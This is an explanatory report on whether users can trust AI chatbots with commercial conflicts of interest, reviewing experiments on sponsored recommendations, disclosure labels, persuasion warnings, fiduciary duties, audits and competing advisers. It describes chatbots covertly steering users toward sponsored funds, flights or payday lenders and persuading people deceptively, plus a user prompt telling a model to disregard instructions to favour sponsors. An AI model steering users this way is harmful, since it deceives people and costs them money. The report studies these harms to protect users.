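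The human advisers worked for a disclosed commission of £2.50. Ordinary people were clearly less persuasive than the bank's chatbot, by 9.9 points when they promoted the better fund and 13.6 points when they promoted the worse one. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 took part. When professionals promoted the worse fund, they did almost as much damage as the chatbots, and the difference could be due to chance.

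Being good at the task did not protect people from biased advice. Participants who invested 67 units or more chose the better fund 87.7% of the time on their own, but less than half the time when a chatbot promoted the other one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that some may have picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, a familiar rule of thumb that happened to give them the right answer. Someone who chooses that way may be unable to answer a chatbot's fluent argument against their choice.

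The same rule of thumb misled people who invested less, who had the most to lose by ignoring chatbots. Only 28.1% of them chose the better fund unaided, but 74% to 86% did with a chatbot that promoted it.

Users' satisfaction was also a poor guide to whether the advice was biased. People who used the neutrally presented chatbot rated its advice 4.08 out of 5 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. No single customer could detect that gap, though a firm could detect it across thousands of customers.

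### Labels that people miss

In both experiments, the researchers made sure participants received the disclosure. Labels in ordinary use are easier to overlook. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some versions inserted product mentions into the answers, and some of these also showed a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer that contained an ad.

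About half of the people who had the link said they hadn't noticed it, and almost nobody clicked on it. Most people in the advertising groups noticed brand names in the answers, but many took them for helpful suggestions. One participant couldn't tell whether it was advertising because the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". Answers with unlabeled ads scored higher for credibility and helpfulness than answers with no ads. Once participants learned about the ads, they often called the practice manipulative.

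Only 58 people saw the labelled version, and a larger label would presumably work better. But poor visibility can't be the whole problem, because the book buyers received a warning in advance as well as labels. Some people miss a disclosure, and others read it but barely change their decision.

### Why disclosure does so little

Researchers found the same weakness in advice from people long before chatbots gave any. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accuracy. Advisers with better information about the jar sent them suggestions, but some of these advisers earned more when the guesses were too high.

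When the advisers disclosed their conflict of interest, they exaggerated more. The people guessing did discount the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than they did without disclosure. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported a similar result from a later experiment with house prices in Pittsburgh. Sunita Sah's 2019 replication of that paper found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving advice. Disclosure therefore probably didn't help them, though it is less certain that it hurt them.

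Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, offer several explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest may not protect people from biased advice. People tend to start from the figure they have heard and adjust it too little, even when they know it may be biased. They also rarely know how much a payment distorts advice, so they can't tell how much to correct for it. Some take the disclosure as a sign of honesty. Advisers may also feel it is acceptable to give biased advice to a client who has been warned.

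Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. In another experiment, people chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth on average more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if the client picked the worse roll. When advisers recommended that roll, 52% of clients followed the advice if the adviser kept quiet about this interest, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. Clients who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt awkward refusing it, because refusal would imply that the adviser was corrupt. Clients were much less likely to follow the bad advice if an outside source told them about the conflict privately.

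That pressure should be weaker with a chatbot, since a user who rejects its advice offends nobody. A chatbot also has no conscience that disclosure could ease. In the book experiment, the models used almost the same tactics with labels as without them, although they sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The people who write a chatbot's instructions could still feel that a label entitles them to push harder. Users also still adjust too little and don't know how much to adjust. This may be why disclosure seems to have been merely ineffective in the chatbot experiments, whereas it sometimes backfired with human advisers.

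A user also can't work out a trust region from a disclosure such as "We may earn a commission" alone, because it doesn't include the probability that the adviser is honest or the direction of the adviser's bias.

Disclosure has worked under favourable conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave biased advice less weight when they also received unbiased advice. But a closer look at the results suggested that both pieces of advice had to arrive together, accurately labelled, and that the biased one had to be clearly biased. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The saver gets one plausible recommendation of Fund B and no other advice to compare it with.

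### Warnings about persuasion

Some warnings do reduce the influence of biased advice. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that developers or users can prompt AI systems to persuade people, and that the systems may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue did not significantly reduce the change further.

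Orchinik and Rand's warning worked much better than DiGiuseppe and Robison's general caution about political bias, which had no detectable effect. This may be because the caution concerned bias that remains despite developers' efforts, whereas the warning described deliberate persuasion. A label that only identifies the writer as an AI doesn't seem to help either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not make policy messages less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels.

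It is less clear why a warning halved persuasion in the political experiments but had so little effect on people shopping for books. People in the political experiments may already have had an opinion they could keep. A reader looking for a new thriller, or a saver who can't compare two funds, has much less to rely on when she stops listening to the chatbot.

Resisting persuasion is also different from correcting for bias. Every chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments tried to change people's minds, so the results don't show whether a warned user would still accept good advice from an honest one. In the fund experiment, an average participant gained 23.6 points from a chatbot that promoted the better fund and lost 29.3 from one that promoted the worse fund. Ignoring the chatbot would therefore have helped on average only if it promoted the worse fund more than about 45% of the time. The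 same threshold applies to someone who halves the chatbot's influence.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The political experiments measured the effects of conversations set up to persuade people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler influence in daily use. They randomly gave 3,160 people one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Some users of the ordinary chatbot also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

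Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a long argument about politics.

This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot can quietly change its users' politics, but it doesn't show that users noticed the bias and corrected for it. They may not have talked about the policy very often. A saver who asks which fund to buy has raised the subject herself and wants a recommendation, so in that respect her situation is closer to the single open conversation. The book experiment also suggests that she could be swayed, since a chatbot that hid its intent still shifted choices by about 14 points in one session, compared with the neutral chatbot.

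### Asking for a comparison table

Users can also try to change the advice before they receive it. When Maier and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' test of sponsored flights, they added short requests to the customer's message. The most effective request was to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. On ten open-weight models, it cut recommendations of the sponsored flight from 46.9% to 1.0%. On the two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53% to zero.

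Other requests also helped:

- Telling the model to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and not to discuss sponsorship, left a rate of 2.4% on the open-weight models.
- Telling it to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors left 3.7%.
- Asking it to drop its role as the booking site's assistant and act as an independent travel adviser left 20.1%, and on two models hardly changed anything.

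The customer had more influence than the operator. The operator's instruction to serve only the customer reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table reduced it to zero.

The table may matter less than the paper's title, *Just Ask for a Table*, suggests. The customer also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked almost as well without a table. Because she had already decided what "better" meant, the model had little to do except compare prices. Her message also listed both flights, so the model couldn't hide the cheaper one. A chatbot that does its own searching could leave that flight out of the table. The researchers tested models rather than people, so the results don't show how many customers would think to make such a request.

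Maier and colleagues accept that the method doesn't solve the most harmful case, in which models recommended payday lenders to people in financial trouble. They did not test the requests in that case. They argue that someone who needs money urgently can't shop around, so only safety training of the models would help. Even a neutral table comparing two payday lenders would give the user only bad options. She needs to hear about alternatives, such as asking her landlord for more time, and asking the model to compare the sponsors' loans won't produce them.

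### Questions users can handle themselves

Users can protect themselves best when they know what they want, can see all the options and can easily check the important facts. Flights often meet these conditions, because a customer can set her own limits on price and schedule and look up fares elsewhere. So do many phone contracts and household goods when they differ mainly in price.

The choice between Greubel and colleagues' funds could meet them too, but a table of the fees wouldn't be enough. Each fund is cheaper on one fee, so the table wouldn't show which costs less overall. The user would have to ask how much of her planned investment would remain after both fees, then check the multiplication on a calculator. Nobody has tested whether this works against a chatbot that is promoting the worse fund, but a false answer would at least be easy to catch.

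Other factors partly protect people's political opinions from biased advice. People usually hold views already, hear from many other sources and don't have to decide the same day. A badly chosen book costs little, and a reader can try a few pages before she buys it.

Users are much less able to protect themselves from biased advice when they can't judge quality even after seeing the facts. A patient can compare the prices of two suitable drugs, but she usually can't tell whether the chatbot has exaggerated the side effects of one. The book experiment suggests that such caveats about the alternatives are hard to notice and may be especially persuasive.

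The saver can work out what Fund B's higher charge will cost her and how much the manager must beat the index by to make up for it. She can't check whether the manager will succeed, and a chatbot promoting Fund B can accept her arithmetic and emphasize the manager's talent. But the arithmetic leaves her with a narrower question, which she can ask someone who earns nothing from either fund.

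## Whether legal duties, outside checks and rival advisers can justify trust

The saver may not know anyone who understands funds and earns nothing from them. If she can't detect bias in her chatbot's advice, something else has to prevent or expose it. The law could require the operator to be loyal to her, an auditor could inspect the chatbot, or competing chatbots could make it unprofitable to mislead her.

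### Loyalty and care

People usually owe fiduciary duties when they make important decisions for someone who can't check those decisions, as a trustee does when managing a family's money. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers often owe them too. Under the duty of loyalty, fiduciaries must not put their own interests, or a third party's, ahead of the client's. Under the duty of care, they must use competent and informed judgment, which includes finding out what they need to know. A fiduciary who could have discovered a problem but never looked has breached this duty, even if their decisions turned out well.

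In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that companies owe fiduciary duties to people who use their AI assistants over a long period. Users come to depend on an assistant but can't see how the company trains, tests or changes it. Lange accepts that this isn't enough to create a fiduciary duty, since employers also have power over their employees' interests without being their fiduciaries. He thinks the duty arises because the company implicitly undertakes to act for the user when it designs the assistant to present itself as doing so. Courts can treat such an undertaking as binding even if the company disclaims it in the small print.

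On this view, the saver has a good claim because she had already consulted the chatbot about her tax return and her mortgage. Someone who asked it a single question would have a weaker claim. The duty falls on whoever controls the relevant feature, so the operator that added the instruction about Fund B would owe her loyalty even if another firm had trained the model.

Erickson (2026) makes a similar proposal in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, based on chatbots' human manner. If a company designs a chatbot to seem like an attentive adviser, Erickson argues, the company should take on an adviser's responsibilities, which it does not currently have. A chatbot with a conflict of interest would have to disclose the conflict, remove it or, if it was harmful enough, refuse to answer. For example, a user who asked about small-business loans would learn that payday lenders had funded the platform.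 Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone a duty by saying that the companies behind it can.

Disclosure is the weakest of these remedies, given how little it helped people in the experiments with books and funds. Lange similarly doubts that it helps to warn users that a chatbot flatters them, since they forget the warning or assume the current answer is an exception. A refusal would protect the saver better, because she would have to ask someone else.

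Lange's own rule is stricter. A company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must keep the conflict from influencing decisions that affect users. If it can't do that either, it must stop the conflicted activity.

Correcting the assistant's answers does not meet this standard. Suppose the operator noticed that its chatbot was recommending Fund B too often and adjusted it until the recommendations were fair. The saver would get better advice, but the operator would still control the chatbot and earn the commission, so it would face the same temptation in its next decision. Lange makes this argument about companies that profit from engagement (the time and attention users give an assistant), but it applies equally well to commissions.

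A duty of loyalty can also be enforced without proof that the advice harmed the saver. She might have to wait twenty years for that proof, which would defeat a simple rule against bad advice. Lange points out that a trustee who invests a client's money in a business from which the trustee profits has breached her duty even if the business succeeds. A court could likewise find the operator disloyal without deciding which fund was better.

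An operator can give up a commission or accept the same payment from every fund, but Lange thinks engagement is harder to separate from the advice because companies may train assistants directly on measures of how long people stay. He recommends putting engagement and product design in separate teams, recording the reasons for decisions that affect users, having outsiders review the training, and making particular people accountable. He warns that companies may adopt these measures for show and leave the conflict in place.

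### What happened when brokers faced a fiduciary duty

Some evidence suggests that a duty of loyalty changes the advice people get from human advisers. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied American sales of variable annuities, which are retirement products whose value depends on investments. Insurers typically paid brokers higher commissions for selling the more expensive ones, and sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the Department of Labor proposed holding brokers to a fiduciary standard, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%.

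Sales of all variable annuities fell by only 19% over the same period, from $32 billion in the first quarter of 2015 to $26 billion a year later, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. A general loss of interest in annuities therefore can't explain the whole drop. The department didn't issue its final rule until April 2016, so brokers and insurers seem to have responded to the prospect of the duty. The Trump administration then began to undermine the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018.

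These are before-and-after figures, and they don't show what people bought instead or whether some lost access to advice. Still, the fall in sales of expensive products is large, and is what one would expect if brokers had been steering clients toward products that paid high commissions.

A similar duty might change chatbots' advice less, because an operator's instructions to a chatbot are usually secret. A broker who kept selling expensive annuities would have been easy to accuse, since anyone can compare the expenses of two annuities. Even among human financial advisers, American regulators have imposed a fiduciary duty on only some, according to *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*. A 2019 federal rule, Regulation Best Interest, more generally forbids advisers to put their own interests ahead of investors'.

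The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on the chance of discovery. In the earlier example, cheating earns the operator $600 and costs it $960 in fees if the saver finds out. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a court would have to impose a penalty of more than $11,040 per customer to make honesty more profitable. If audits raised the chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $240 would be enough.

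### Users with opposed interests

One objection is that a company can't be loyal to all its users when some of them want opposite things. A lawyer can decline to represent both sides in a lawsuit, but a popular chatbot is probably already advising both.

The objection is weaker when users only need separate advice. A chatbot can help a buyer negotiate the price of a house and help the seller in another conversation, as long as it doesn't pass information between them. Loyalty to every user is harder when they want the same scarce thing. If fifty users ask a chatbot to find them a cheap flat and only one is available, any rule for deciding whom to tell first will favour someone.

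Companies also make design choices that suit some users and not others. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this is good for them, even though some had set theirs up to behave differently. He argues that this breaches another fiduciary duty, good faith, even if the developer is right about what is good for people, because the users never gave it the authority to make that choice. He thinks the developer should offer the change as an option where possible. That could settle a disagreement about settings, but not the competition for the flat. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

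None of this justifies denying the saver a duty of loyalty, because she takes nothing from other savers by buying Fund A.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised broader objections to earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. In Lange's summary, they argue that the platforms' businesses have built-in conflicts of interest, that courts would struggle to enforce the duty on such a scale, and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his proposal to long-term AI assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation. This makes the duty more manageable, but a company that depends on sponsors would still have to be loyal to users who may pay it nothing.

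### What an auditor would need to see

Lange wants reviewers who have no commercial ties to the developer and are free to publish what they find. They would see its training data, its systems for monitoring harm and its own estimates of what better monitoring would cost. He proposes this mainly to check whether a developer has taken enough care, but an auditor checking its loyalty would need similar independence and access. For the saver's chatbot, the auditor would need to see:

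- the operator's instructions, including earlier versions
- its contracts with sponsors, to learn which recommendations earn money
- the objectives that the developer used in training
- a working copy of the chatbot, with permission to change its instructions

Some biases come from an assistant's training objectives rather than its instructions. Lange sees no conflict of interest in training an assistant on evidence that users benefited. Training it on users' reported satisfaction may reward flattery by mistake, which is a failure of care. This becomes disloyalty if the company knows about the flattery and leaves it because fixing it would reduce engagement. Training on engagement measures that the company uses to retain users or make money from them creates a direct conflict.

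The auditor could use the working copy to run the test that the saver can't. Suppose the chatbot recommends Fund B in 80% of test conversations, but in only 50% when the auditor deletes the line about the commission, and in 20% when the auditor changes the line to favour Fund A. That would show that the instruction influences the advice. If the figure stayed at 80% each time, the auditor would need to look for a cause in the model's training or the material it reads, or consider that Fund B might be better for most of the test customers.

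Since a clean result covers only the version tested, the auditor would also need a reliable record of later changes.

### What six American companies have agreed to

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models and to have both an internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent board members is to oversee all of this.

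CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by December 31, 2026. They have until January 31, 2027, to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, so some auditors may start work before there are standards to check.

The published commitments don't mention conflicts of interest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the monitoring is to cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. The list of risks is open-ended, because the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) introduces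 it with "areas like", so an auditor could also look at sponsored advice if the company agreed.

But in the same text, the stated aim is to ensure that the companies' technology "behaves as intended". The saver's chatbot behaves as its operator intended when it recommends Fund B, so an auditor could apply that standard correctly and find nothing wrong. The accord also concerns companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. If the saver's operator is a bank using one of those models, the bank has not signed the accord, and an audit of the developer would probably not cover the bank's instructions to the chatbot. If the audits covered advertising and fees, they could be more useful to people who use ChatGPT or Meta's Muse, where the developer is also the operator.

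Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so the companies seem free to choose their own auditors. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a conflict of interest of their own.

The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text raises the possibility of making these steps law later. Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that he described the approach as corporate "self-policing". The accord can reasonably give a user some reassurance about hacking or weapons, but it gives her almost no evidence about whose interests her chatbot serves when she asks for advice.

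### How rivals can keep each other honest

Competition between advisers might justify trust without a court or an auditor. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, several biased advisers can serve a user as well as a single perfectly loyal one would.

Suppose a second chatbot enters the market and earns a commission on Fund A. Each fund is equally likely to be better for the saver, and choosing the better one leaves her $500 better off than choosing the worse one. Each operator values her gain as much as she does, perhaps because successful customers stay, but it also earns $1,000 if she buys its sponsor's fund. The average results are as follows:

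| What the saver does | Her gain | Payoff to Fund A's chatbot | Payoff to Fund B's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys Fund A | $250 | $1,250 | $250 |
| Always buys Fund B | $250 | $250 | $1,250 |
| Always buys the better fund | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If Fund B's chatbot were the only one, its operator would want her to buy Fund B every time. But if Fund A had a chatbot too, that chatbot's operator would earn only $250 when she always bought Fund B, and could raise this to $1,000 by having the chatbot show her which fund was better.

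The same thing happens if she sometimes picks the worse fund. She buys exactly one fund, so the two commissions always add up to $1,000, and each of her mistakes lowers the operators' combined payoff. At least one operator must then earn less than the $1,000 it would get if she knew the truth, so it gains by telling her. In the only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, she always buys the better fund.

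Collina and colleagues generalise this to any number of advisers. Let *u* be the user's payoff and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ the payoffs of *k* advisers, all of which depend on her choice and on the facts. The condition is that for some weights *w* that are not negative and add up to 1, and some constant *c*,

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*

for every choice and every possible state of the facts. In other words, some average of the advisers' aims must come close to the user's own. In the example, weights of one half give *u* + $500, so the fit is exact with *c* = −$500, and *ε* is zero. If the condition holds, and a loyal adviser could have told the user her best choice, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2*ε* worse than she would have done with that adviser.

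In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical AI models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every model prefers better treatments but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Since each drug has a single maker, these biases cancel out if all the relevant companies take part.

The proof works only if the advisers care at least somewhat about the user's result. If the two operators cared only about commissions, no average of their aims would match the saver's, because a commission doesn't depend on which fund is better. Collina and colleagues cite a separate result by Dilip Ravindran and Zhihan Cui that advisers with exactly opposed interests can also end up revealing everything. But that result holds only under narrower conditions, one of which is that the user has a different best choice in every possible state of the facts.

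The advisers also have to respond to each other, so getting two opinions may not be enough. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, each of whom knows the truth but plans as if the other didn't exist. Suppose 60 of 90 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can stay silent, because a judge who knew only those numbers would convict everyone. The defence lawyer recommends acquittal for all 30 innocent defendants and 30 of the guilty ones. Half of those recommendations are correct, which is just enough for the judge to follow them. The judge then decides 60 of the 90 cases correctly, the same number as if neither lawyer had spoken. A prosecutor who took the defence into account would point out the 30 guilty defendants whom the defence wanted acquitted.

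Similarly, a saver who puts her question to two chatbots may gain little if their operators design them for customers who ask only one.

The theorem also assumes idealised people and companies. The user has to know how each chatbot behaves and draw the right conclusions from what it tells her, and the companies have to reach the equilibrium of a game that is very hard to solve. In small simulations with up to six advisers, the user generally did better as more advisers joined, and a second adviser often helped her significantly. In another version of the theory, competition protects the user under weaker assumptions, but she has to evaluate all the advisers in advance and then use only the best one. The saver couldn't evaluate them all, but a large employer or a consumer organisation might be able to.

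### When every adviser leans the same way

Competition fails if the advisers share a bias. Suppose both operators earn a commission when the saver buys Fund B and nothing when she buys Fund A. Each earns more if she always buys Fund B than if she knows the truth about the funds, so neither has a reason to tell her.

This situation may be common. Fund B's higher charge leaves much more to spend on commissions than Fund A's low one. The insurers in Egan and colleagues' study likewise paid brokers more to sell expensive annuities. If chatbots are funded by commissions, most of them may tend to recommend expensive products, however fiercely they compete.

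The same problem arises if every company profits when people use its chatbot for longer. Any average of the companies' aims then favours longer use, so adding another chatbot of the same kind doesn't help. A chatbot without that bias could help, because the condition would hold if the average gave that chatbot all the weight. It might come from a charity, a public body, or a firm that charges a flat fee and gains nothing from longer conversations.

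Collina and colleagues tested whether combining AI models could bring them closer to a user's values. They made 100 versions of an AI judge by rewording the same instructions. The best weighted combination had about 52% less error than the best single version on moral questions, and over 70% less on film ratings. However, all 100 versions were meant to match the same values and differed mainly by accident, whereas commercial biases may all point in one direction. A simple average also did poorly, and was worse than the best single version on films, so taking a vote among chatbots may not work even without commercial biases.

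*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) also advises against treating a mix of AI providers as an established remedy for bias. It cites a test in which bias still grew along a chain of different models. The saver's chatbots might do better, since neither would build on the other's answer.

People can also misuse advice from several sources. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from one, three or five AI systems. Each system was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further improvement. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform.

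These advisers made honest mistakes. If several chatbots all earned commissions on Fund B, the saver would hear the kind of agreement that people find hardest to resist, but she would learn little about the funds from it.

### When an adviser expects a second opinion

An adviser that expects its client to consult a rival can change its advice in advance. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an institution, such as a bank, whose client may also ask a personal AI assistant. The bank can predict what the assistant will recommend, but it may not know whether the client will consult it. The bank wants the client's final decision to match a target, which could be the truth or whatever suits the bank.

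Suppose the saver thinks she should put 40% of her money in Fund B, her assistant would recommend 30%, and the bank wants her to choose 50%. She averages her own guess with the recommendations she hears. If the bank knows she won't ask the assistant, it recommends 60%, because the average of 40 and 60 is 50. If it knows she will ask, it recommends 80%. The average of 40, 30 and 80 is also 50, so asking the assistant doesn't change her decision.

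She is harder to steer when the bank is unsure whether she will ask the assistant. If there is an even chance that she will, Liu and Sinchaisri's formula gives a recommendation of about 66%. She then chooses about 53% if she doesn't ask and 45% if she does, so the bank misses its target either way. With these weights, the bank does worst when she has a 60% chance of asking. Its expected loss also rises if it can't fully predict the assistant's answer, for instance because the assistant has information about her that the bank lacks.

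The bank's strategy helps her if its target is her best choice and the assistant is wrong, but hurts her if the bank wants to sell Fund B. The model assumes that she believes the inflated figure. A client who realised that the bank was exaggerating to offset her assistant would give the bank's advice less weight, and the bank would have to plan for that too.

Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simple version of the helpful case in a forecasting game with 69 participants. When an institutional adviser offset a personal AI's error, forecasts missed by 24.9 units on average, compared with 30.3 when it didn't. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance. The experiment didn't include an adviser that tried to mislead people, so it doesn't show how well people would resist one.

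In another part of the game, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code but only 24.6% of rounds with a ten-character code, partly because many of their attempts failed. The longer codes always came later, so some people may have become tired or lost interest. Even so, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice in any of the ten rounds that required a code. An operator might therefore be able to keep its customers from comparing advice just by making it slightly inconvenient.
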